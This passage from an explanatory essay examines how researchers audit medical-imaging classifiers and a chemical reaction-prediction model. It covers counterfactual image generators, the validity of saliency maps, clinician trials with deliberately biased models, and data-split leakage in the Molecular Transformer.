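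Darker background skin is the most worrying cue that remains unresolved. It was the second most common difference in clinical images, it consistently appeared in the malignant version, and it was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers might respond to skin tone itself, or to dim lighting or camera settings, which would still affect patients unequally because manufacturers have often tuned cameras for light skin. The generator's darkened images do not distinguish between these causes. DeGrave later used a program to change the brightness of images, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method. Photographing the same people under several lighting conditions would separate the effect of lighting from that of skin tone.

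### Google's panel

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) also covers tasks that doctors aren't trained to do, such as detecting low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) from a photograph of the outer eye. Its method, StylEx, has four stages.

The first step is to train a classifier and check that it predicts well enough to be worth explaining. The team set a threshold of about 0.8 AUC but applied it loosely. The classifiers for smoking and poorly controlled blood sugar reached only about 0.70, so the cues they use explain fairly weak predictions.

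In the second stage, the team trains a generator with 5,952 internal controls, each of which ideally changes one visual property of the image. Training rewards the generator for rebuilding each image so that it looks the same and gets the same classifier output. The controls should therefore cover the properties the classifier responds to.

The third stage selects controls automatically, as described in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023). The team discarded 2,048 controls that tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They turned each of the others up and down on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They kept a control if turning it up and down moved the output in opposite directions and if it passed this threshold on either about 10% of the images in both classes or about 20%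 in one class.

The team used the same 0.15 threshold for every classifier but adjusted the percentages by hand to leave about ten controls for each. The number of surviving cues is therefore a poor guide to how many a classifier uses.

The fourth stage is the panel. For lack of time, it discussed only 15 of the 42 cues that passed the filter.

| Images | What the classifier predicts | AUC | Cues that passed the filter | Cues the panel discussed |
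|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

One expert for each type of image chose the 15, preferring changes that were easy to see, distinct from one another and physiologically plausible. This saves the panel's time, but the last criterion is risky in an audit because a cue that makes no physiological sense may be either a flaw in the generator or a shortcut the classifier uses.

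The panel included two machine learning engineers, two epidemiologists and a specialist in human-computer interaction. The main text also names an ophthalmologist for both kinds of eye photograph and a radiologist for chest X-rays, although the supplement lists two ophthalmologists. Panellists saw each cue in five animated images, together with the changes in the classifier's output. The clinicians first described the visible change. The social scientists then added their views with the clinicians' notes in front of them, and everyone reviewed all the notes before meeting to discuss them. Seeing the clinicians' notes helps panellists who can't read an X-ray, but it also means that they start from the clinician's interpretation.

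Several cues were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. These worked as controls, because a method that failed to find them would be hard to trust on anything else.

### Eyeliner, dark X-rays and other puzzles

In the photographs of the outer eye, one control made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. The machine learning researchers described the change as eye makeup. The medical expert explained that women are more likely than men to wear makeup and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The wider panel narrowed the description to thicker, denser black eyeliner, and the social scientists asked whether the effect would be the same with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the same control raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which supports the medical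 expert's explanation. Lang and colleagues conclude that developers would have to deal with the problem before considering such a model for use.

The chest X-ray finding is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, underexposed X-rays were more likely to get an "abnormal" prediction, but the results section describes overexposed, darker ones. The supplement also describes darker images, so that version is probably correct. The panel's explanation was that hospital staff use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, and that image quality varies more on those machines. This explanation fits either version, since more variation would produce both lighter and darker images. The supplement adds that overexposure is more likely than underexposure on portable machines. Comparing how common dark images are among portable and standard X-rays would test that.

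Another cue was high collarbones in a chest X-ray, which made the classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. Collarbones look higher in X-rays from portable machines. The panel had expected Black patients, who are admitted to hospital at higher rates, to have more of these X-rays, which would have produced the opposite effect. But in this dataset, portable-style views made up 69% of Black patients' X-rays and 76% of White patients', which fits what the classifier did. The panel still considered the use of portable machines an incomplete explanation.

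The most instructive case is the corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. The medical experts first saw this cue without knowing which way it moved the prediction. They expected older patients to tend to have worse blood sugar control, so they thought a thicker ring would make the classifier more likely to predict high blood sugar, but it made that prediction less likely. Researchers who knew the dataset helped find the probable reason. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age later supported this explanation. If the experts had known the direction from the start, they might have found a medical reason for it and never looked at where the photographs came from.

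### What each design can miss

The two audits have different strengths. The dermatology team changed everything that affected the classifier's output at once. A mole might become darker while the skin around it became pinker, so a single pair of images can't show how much each change contributed. StylEx changes one control at a time, which makes effects easier to attribute, although one control may still combine several properties. The dermatologists were blinded and their notes produced counts, while the Google panel mostly knew how each cue affected the prediction and produced explanations through discussion. An auditor could combine the two approaches by having blinded clinicians describe the changes before a panel tries to explain them.

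Neither study measured how much medical training helps in describing the altered images. Only dermatologists described them in the dermatology audit. Google's panel included people without medical training, and the machine learning researchers identified the eye makeup, but the study didn't score their descriptions against the clinicians'. Lang, Traynis and Liu, three of the StylEx researchers, say in their commentary on the dermatology audit, *Explaining counterfactual images* (2023), that physicians' expertise makes auditing such classifiers easier. That is plausible for a blue-white veil, which a layperson wouldn't recognise, but less obvious for a darker mole or a pinker photograph.

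Both methods also depend on what people can see and name. DeGrave points out that classifiers can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists find difficult, so some of the cues classifiers use may have no medical term. Lang and colleagues found cases in which the animation made a change visible but the experts still couldn't describe it clearly or explain it, so free text doesn't help in those cases.

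The generators can also miss cues that the classifiers use. DeGrave suspects that those in the dermatology audit were unlikely to make large changes in shape, such as enlarging a lesion, so an auditor can't conclude that the classifiers don't use size just because it doesn't appear among the cues. Features that rarely appear in the images, such as sutures, may also go undetected. StylEx works best on standardised images and may work poorly on clinical photographs of skin, where background, distance and lighting vary. The dermatology team still managed to train its generators on fewer than a thousand of these photographs.

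### Shortcut, sign or discovery

Once doctors have named a cue, someone has to decide whether the classifier should use it. The cue may be a legitimate sign, a shortcut or a possible discovery. A legitimate sign has a sound connection to the task that the field already accepts. A shortcut has no sound connection to the task, and a possible discovery might have one that nobody has yet established. A cue's category can change as evidence comes in.

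One question is whether the classifier responds to the cue that the doctors named or to something that changed along with it. DeGrave's thesis describes a study of surgical skin markings that tested this directly. Investigators compared the output of an approved skin-cancer classifier before and after they applied gentian violet ink to patients' skin. The lesion was the same each time, so the ink caused the difference. A similar test for eyeliner would be to photograph people just before and just after they put it on, because their haemoglobin wouldn't change in those few minutes.

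Newer generators might make such tests possible for cues that nobody can apply to a patient. Havaei's *PRISM* describes a generator that takes text instructions and can show what a patient's body would look like without a particular disease. The accompanying paper was accepted for a 2025 medical imaging conference. If a tool like this could add an irregular pigment network to a mole, dermatologists could test that cue much as DeGrave and colleagues tested colour. They would still have to check that nothing else in the image had changed.

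Auditors must also find out why the cue predicts the disease. Lang and colleagues stress that their method wasn't designed to establish causes. Changing a control shows that the classifier's output depends on something in the redrawn image, but not how that thing relates to the patient's health. For eyeliner, the natural next step is to compare women of the same age. If those who wear it are no more likely to have low haemoglobin than those who don't, eyeliner is a shortcut that stands in for sex and age. Sex is a reasonable input, and a clinic could enter it directly. A model that relies on eyeliner instead may miss low haemoglobin in women who don't wear any.

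Dark X-rays need a similar comparison, made separately for portable and standard images. If darkness predicts abnormality only when the two kinds are mixed, the classifier is detecting which machine the staff used. Lang and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each kind. Testing on more images from the same hospitals wouldn't show whether this is happening, because staff there would still be using portable machines for the sickest patients.

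Brown spots on the background skin may be a medically relevant cue for melanoma, because they can be a mark of sun damage and sun exposure is a risk factor. An auditor might still reasonably have called them a shortcut, since established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't include them. Earlier research had suggested that classifiers use sun damage around a lesion to identify two other skin conditions, actinic keratosis and Bowen disease. According to DeGrave, a later study found that paying attention to this damage improved people's diagnosis of actinic keratosis, and that melanomas have sun damage around them more often than benign moles do. The later study's evidence came from measurements on patients and from doctors' performance, which didn't depend on any classifier's output.

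This doesn't vindicate the five classifiers, since brown spots moved some of their predictions towards benign. An auditor has to judge both the cue and the direction of its effect. Dark pigment is a well-established sign of melanoma, but it moved ModelDerm's predictions towards benign on dermoscopic images.

Paler eyelid margins are StylEx's most interesting possible discovery. They made the classifier more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar, and the panel suggested that they might be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which lie along the edge of the eyelid. The main support for this explanation is that the disease is more common in people with diabetes. But everyone in the dataset had diabetes, and the classifier had to identify those with poor control. The panel also listed makeup, medication and irritants as other possible causes. I would treat the link to gland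 disease as a hypothesis until ophthalmologists who don't know the patients' blood sugar have examined the glands directly, in people without makeup and at more than one clinic. If gland disease were equally common at every level of blood sugar, the panel's explanation would fail, though the classifier might still use the cue.

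## Explanations that mislead the doctors who read them

Google's panel had to interpret each altered photograph itself. Doctors who use AI in a clinic more often get an answer with a ready-made explanation, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a paragraph of reasons. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* if the reader finds it convincing.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's age, which it estimates from how dense the bones look in a chest X-ray. A heat map that highlights the collarbones and spine is faithful to the model, but doctors would find it implausible because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. If the map instead highlights a cloudy patch in the left lung, it looks plausible but is unfaithful, because it hides the model's flawed reliance on age.

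Doctors can judge whether a heat map is plausible by looking at it, but not whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), experts reported more trust in the model in 86.7% of their evaluations after seeing its heat maps. The paper cautions that experts' agreement with a heat map can't establish that it is faithful.

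### Testing whether a map depends on the model

An edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes, would trace the ribs and heart in a chest X-ray. The result might look like a sensible explanation, but it would be the same for every model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test for this problem, which replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Take a model with two inputs:

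f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For a linear model with two inputs weighted w₁ and w₂, an explanation based on how sensitive the output is to each input is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. In a deep network, the tester randomises one layer after another and compares each new explanation map with the original, for example by correlating their pixel rankings. A related test makes the same comparison after retraining the model on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real task. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

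*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much can be learned about a method from whether it passes a sanity check. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the result depends partly on the images. Passing doesn't establish that a map is faithful to the model either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed greatly when the model's weights were randomised, and concludes that they highlight what the model sees. But the test only establishes that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does could still highlight the wrong region.

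Another test removes the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's output falls. One common score is

AOPC = (1 / (K + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to K

where x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image without its k highest-ranked regions. A higher score suggests a more faithful map, although an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the output.

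*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested explanation methods on models that detect cancer in tissue images, measuring both agreement with pathologists and faithfulness to the model. GradCAM++ agreed best with pathologists' outlines of the tumours. According to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026), the overlap averaged 0.52 of the total area that its maps and the outlines covered. But SHAP had the best score on AOPC, the measure of faithfulness, at 0.61. A hospital that let its pathologists pick the tool by eye would probably choose GradCAM++, even though SHAP is more faithful by this measure.

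### Planting a shortcut to see who finds it

The most direct test is to build a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class, j, and measured how far the model came to rely on the cue:

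score = P(model answers j once the cue is added | model didn't answer j before)

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue.

They then measured how similar each map looked to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. Two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. On tagged hand X-rays, three methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the spurious model, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81. But for the normal model, which ignored the tag, the four methods still scored 0.46 to 0.61, with Guided Backpropagation again the highest. A method that highlights any conspicuous mark will find a planted tag even when the model ignores it, which raises a false alarm. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

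An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images to look at. For three of the methods, the spurious model's maps of these images had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 to the normal model's, which is weak by the paper's scale. So the maps differed, but an auditor who has only the spurious model can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also had 200 people rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types tested, so explanations made them more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject it. The only group that rejected the model, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and had TCAV, a method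 that estimates how much a model's output depends on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a person might not notice a difference that shows up in the score.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased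 model's. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The biases were crude. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the age-biased model's heat maps came from a network trained to predict age. These maps highlighted features such as low bone density. In one example, the patient didn't have pneumonia and the map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

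Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), or 9.1 with heat maps (4.9 to 13.2). The heat maps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. The trial shows that a heat map isn't a dependable safeguard, even when the fault is simple and the map highlights it.

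### Lay people and primary care doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared types of explanation in two experiments. In one, 623 lay people sorted skin photographs into melanomas and harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed photographs drawn from a set that covered dozens of skin diseases. Each participant saw 12 images and received the AI's answer and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. Participants saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis in half the experimental conditions, and afterwards in the other half.

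For the lay group, the AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 images, and average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| Help given to lay people | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, adding written reasons would do worse than showing only the AI's answer if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the written reason it gave was that the mole's two halves didn't match.

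The physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 points from 11.5%. The AI's answer alone helped most (25.8 points) and written reasons helped least (17.7), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wrong answers from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

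That may be true, but the physicians' resilience is hard to measure because their accuracy started at only 11.5%, so wrong advice couldn't lower it much. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong AI answers, so at 11.5% accuracy roughly three quarters of physicians would be labeled deferential even if they ignored the AI. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

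The evidence on timing is also mixed. Participants' final accuracy was about the same whether they saw the AI's answer first or afterwards. Among physicians given written reasons, seeing the answer first raised the proportion classed as deferential by 19 percentage points, but that measure has the weakness just described. The version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may" strengthen anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

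### Trials in which explanations helped

Other trials have had better results. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). Each person read every scan three times, in random order: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The Lancet Digital Health published the trial in 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. At that rate, a reader who is right 75% of the time without AI would be right about 85% of the time.

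Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Part of the reason may be that the AI was right on 80% of scans, which gave readers four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. The annotations helped mainly by making readers more willing to accept correct advice, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. This benefits patients, but it isn't evidence that annotations help readers detect a faulty model.

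*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI, and by 7.2 points over GPT-4's standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to doctors becoming better at spotting errors, but their figures give this little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers and 30.6% of the standard ones. When the diagnosis was right, they followed 90.8% of the step-by-step answers with a correct explanation and 94.0% of those with an incorrect one.

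GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% compared with 75%. The benefit of the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. A list of five possible diagnoses did worst. Radiologists followed 80.0% of its wrong first choices when the explanation was also wrong.

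The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane's team, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided, then with AI and finally with AI plus heat maps. The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's advice before doing their own reading, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

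The reduction is large, but everyone used the heat maps last, after two earlier rounds with the same mammograms. The team also altered the recommendations but not the model. If the heat maps still came from the unaltered model, they contained evidence for the right answer, which a mistaken model wouldn't provide.

| Study | Explanation | Effect of wrong or biased advice alone | Effect with the explanation |
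|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | Accuracy fell 11.3 points | Fell 9.1 points |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written reasons | Accuracy fell 14.6 points | Fell 21.1 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | Readers followed 30.6% | Followed 30.4% |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Pesapane's team) | Heat map | Readers followed 36.1% | Followed 17.8% |

In some other studies, explanations produce small average gains over AI without explanations. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports a gain of 2.8 points among dermatologists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The further gain from heat maps wasn't significant.

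### Why readers miss the fault

The best-supported explanation for why doctors are misled is that they defer to the machine, because the harm appears even when there is no explanation to misread. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions also made doctors less accurate when no heat map was shown.

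Clinicians were still misled when a heat map highlighted the wrong body part, which deference doesn't explain. The most likely cause is that the map, though faithful to the model, gave them the wrong kind of information. It highlighted bone, but the fault was a rule about age, and clinicians had to infer that rule while diagnosing a sick patient. The results from Adebayo and colleagues fit this explanation, because the only method that led people to reject the model named the shortcut in words. Heat maps are particularly poor at conveying cues with no location, such as age or overall image quality.

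Laboratory tests have shown that explanation tools can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but this can't explain the result with the age-biased model, because its map did highlight signs of age. The problem matters more for the written explanations in the skin experiments. GPT-4V was explaining the answer of a separate image classifier, so its text justified that answer without showing how the classifier reached it. Lay people followed this text more than any other kind of help.

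The evidence that untrained readers are to blame is weaker. Training might help clinicians recognise a biased model, but the trial by Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this. In the dog-breed study, a warning about shortcuts wasn't enough for people using heat maps, even though many of the participants had experience with machine learning. Medical experience seems to make doctors defer less to AI, but the mammogram results show that experienced doctors can still defer to it a lot.

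### One patient or many

These clinicians all had to diagnose patients, not decide whether the model was fit for use. A doctor needs to know whether the model's answer is right for one patient, while an auditor needs to know what the model relies on and when that will cause errors. If an 84-year-old does have pneumonia, the age-biased model gives the right answer and a doctor who accepts it has made no mistake, but the auditor should still reject the model.

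Diagnosis trials also favor persuasive explanations. When the AI is right on 80% of cases, anything that makes doctors agree with it more will tend to raise their average accuracy. In an audit, that persuasiveness is a hazard because it can lead experts to overlook the model's errors. Auditors can guard against this by withholding the model's answer, as the dermatology team did when it showed doctors pairs of altered images. This is usually impractical for a doctor in a clinic or a security analyst deciding whether one alert is real, because they need the answer at once.

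Auditors can also look for patterns that no single case reveals. Suppose a radiologist finds 20% of heat maps odd when the model is sound and 40% when it is faulty. One odd map only doubles the odds that the model is faulty, but 12 odd maps out of 30 raise them about 23-fold if the cases are independent. This works only if the heat-map tool behaves differently on sound and faulty models. If it highlights a hospital tag whether or not the model uses the tag, thirty maps will repeat the same false alarm, so the auditor also needs maps from a model known to ignore the tag.

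Many faults can be found without a heat map. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues may overlook a change in an AI system's performance after a software update, and recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of representative cases. With known diagnoses for a few hundred patients, an auditor could group the age-biased model's errors by age and find that false alarms jump at age 80. But someone has to think of grouping them by age, and a radiologist who has seen the same bright collarbones on thirty X-rays might suggest it.

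## Checking a chemistry model's reasons against known chemistry

Chemists can test a model's reasons more freely than doctors, who could not ethically have sent asthmatic pneumonia patients home to find out whether a model was right about them. If chemists suspect that a prediction depends on a fluorine atom, they can swap in a different group on the drawn molecule and run the model again. If the answer matters enough, they can make the molecule and try the reaction. For many common reactions they also know the mechanism, meaning which bonds break and form, in what order, and why one product is favored over another.

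Friedel–Crafts acylation attaches an acyl group (a carbon chain that begins with a carbon–oxygen double bond) to a benzene ring, which has six carbon atoms. If the ring already carries another group, that group largely determines where the acyl group attaches. Fluorine steers it to the *para* position, directly opposite the fluorine. Groups that pull electrons out of the ring, such as nitro, steer it to the *meta* position, two atoms away. A model that predicts the para product for fluorobenzene is correct, but an auditor also wants to know whether the fluorine influenced the prediction.

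### From a prediction back to atoms and training data

*Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* (Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee, 2021) audited the Molecular Transformer, then the leading model for predicting what a reaction produces. The model works like a translation program. It takes the starting materials and reagents in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), and outputs the product in the same notation, with a probability. It was trained on about 480,000 reactions that software had extracted from US patents.

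To find out which parts of the input a prediction depended on, they used integrated gradients. This method gives each part i of an input x a score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output and x′ is a baseline, an input that carries no information. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to x, and the integral adds up how sensitive the output is to part i along the way. The scores of all the parts sum to F(x) − F(x′).

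In 4-fluoroacetophenone, a benzene ring has a fluorine on one side and an acyl group, which contains a carbonyl (C=O), on the other. A hypothetical model predicts binding to some protein only when a molecule has both fluorine (x₁ = 1) and a carbonyl (x₂ = 1), so F = x₁x₂. The baseline has neither. Along the path from the baseline to the molecule, both inputs equal α, so the sensitivity to fluorine is also α, and its score is ∫α dα = ½. The carbonyl also scores ½, and the ring scores 0. A second model uses only the fluorine, F = x₁, so fluorine scores 1 and the other two score 0. Both models predict binding here, and they would agree on an entire test set if every fluorinated molecule in it had a carbonyl. Their scores still differ, and a chemist can confirm that the models differ by replacing the C=O with CH₂, which lowers the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second's at 1.

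Kovács and colleagues had to adjust the method for reactions. A predicted product is wrong if any atom is missing, so every input atom affects its probability. They therefore explained the difference in probability between the true product and a plausible wrong one. They used a row of full stops as the baseline, because a full stop in SMILES only separates molecules. They considered a group important if its score was well above what it would get if the total were spread evenly over the input. Choosing the plausible wrong product takes knowledge of chemistry, so this method needs a domain expert from the start.

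They also traced predictions to training reactions. Averaging the activations at the end of the model's encoder, the half that reads the input, gives 256 numbers for each reaction. If u and v are these lists for two reactions, their similarity is

score(u, v) = 1 / (1 + ‖u − v‖)

The highest-scoring training reactions are the ones that the model represents most similarly to the new reaction, and a chemist can check whether they involve the same kind of chemistry.

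### Three reactions

Kovács and colleagues began with epoxidation, which turns a carbon–carbon double bond into a three-membered ring containing oxygen. In a molecule with two double bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts first because it is richer in electrons. The model predicted the right product in their example, and the two methyl groups responsible for the preference had clearly positive scores. It also got two further reactions from the literature right, one of them with a reagent that appeared only 14 times in the training data. They concluded that the model was right for the right reason, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the main example, the model gave the correct product a probability only 0.025 higher than the alternative, and other parts of the molecule had scores that were hard to interpret. Guessing between two products would also get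 both further reactions right a quarter of the time.

The Diels–Alder reaction joins two molecules into a six-membered ring. For this reaction, the model gave a plainly wrong answer and assigned the possible products a probability of zero. Scores for atoms would have been of little use, so the team looked up the most similar training reactions. The closest was an erroneous entry, and the next two formed carbon–carbon bonds by an unrelated reaction. The team then searched the whole dataset for the Diels–Alder pattern and found only seven matches, so the model had hardly any examples to learn from.

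The model correctly predicted the para product of a Friedel–Crafts acylation from a patent, but for the wrong reason. The fluorine had a low score and the reagent a much higher one. These scores alone didn't prove a fault, since a model has to use the reagent to recognise the type of reaction. The team proved it by replacing the fluorine with several groups that direct the reaction to the meta position, after which the model still predicted para. For one of these groups, an amide, the score correctly favoured meta, but the prediction didn't change.

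The cause may have been the training data, in which para products outnumbered meta products so heavily that always answering "para" would be right for 98% of these reactions. To test this, Kovács and colleagues generated artificial reactions, trained the model on three mixtures of them, and tested it on 177 reactions of each kind. With equal numbers of para and meta reactions in training, the model soon predicted both equally often. With nine para reactions to every meta one, it predicted para more often, though less so after longer training. With 3,000 para and 30 meta reactions, it never learned to predict meta. The balanced result shows that the architecture can learn to give both answers. The last result is harder to interpret, because the meta examples were few in number as well as in proportion. Training on 30 of each would separate these two causes.

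A synthetic chemist might also point out that groups that steer to meta make the ring less reactive, and that Friedel–Crafts acylation generally fails on a ring as unreactive as nitrobenzene. Yet the artificial data include nitrobenzene as a starting material that always gives a meta product. For some of these rings the best answer is probably "no reaction", which the model could not have learned because, as Kovács and colleagues point out, the patent data contain no failures. Meta products may also be scarce in patents partly because some of these reactions don't work, and chemists rarely patent reactions that fail. Para is still the wrong prediction, but a developer who only added more meta examples could produce a model that predicts products this reaction can't make.

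The audit's three researchers, all at Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory, supplied both the interpretability methods and the chemistry, without a separate panel of chemists. They cite a standard undergraduate textbook for two of the three reactions, and they didn't run any reactions themselves. Their altered molecules were convincing because chemists established long ago how common groups affect where an incoming group attaches.

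### What happened on a corrected dataset

The model's reported accuracy of 90% seemed hard to reconcile with these failures. Part of the explanation was that many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training data. Medicinal chemists often make a series of molecules by varying one core structure, and a random split puts members of the same series in both the training and test sets. Kovács and colleagues measured how similar products were using Tanimoto similarity, the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in either. After a random half-and-half split, 78% of test reactions had a product with a similarity above 0.5 to a product in the training set.

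They then moved reactions out of the test set if their products were too similar to any in training, and retrained two models:

| Test set | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 (graph-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Similarity below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Similarity below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Every reaction type in the new test sets also appeared in training, so the models weren't tested on unfamiliar types. But the new split raised the number of distinct reaction types in the test set from about 3,000 to 4,900, so rarer reactions may account for some of the drop in accuracy. The correction gives a more realistic measure of accuracy, but it doesn't fix the Friedel–Crafts fault because it leaves the excess of para products in place.

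Later work found similar gaps. Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, trained a very similar model on another patent collection. Its accuracy was 65% with a random split, 58% when all reactions from a document stayed on the same side of the split, and 55% when all reactions by an author did. In *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models* (2023), the Molecular Transformer scored 73.5% overall on a random split of patent reactions, but 54.9% for putting the change at the right position in the molecule. The Friedel–Crafts mistake is this kind of error. The easier random split remains common. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) reports results on the standard split, but warns that this split misses the failures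 that matter most in chemistry. It adds tests with unusually heavy products and an unseen type of reaction.

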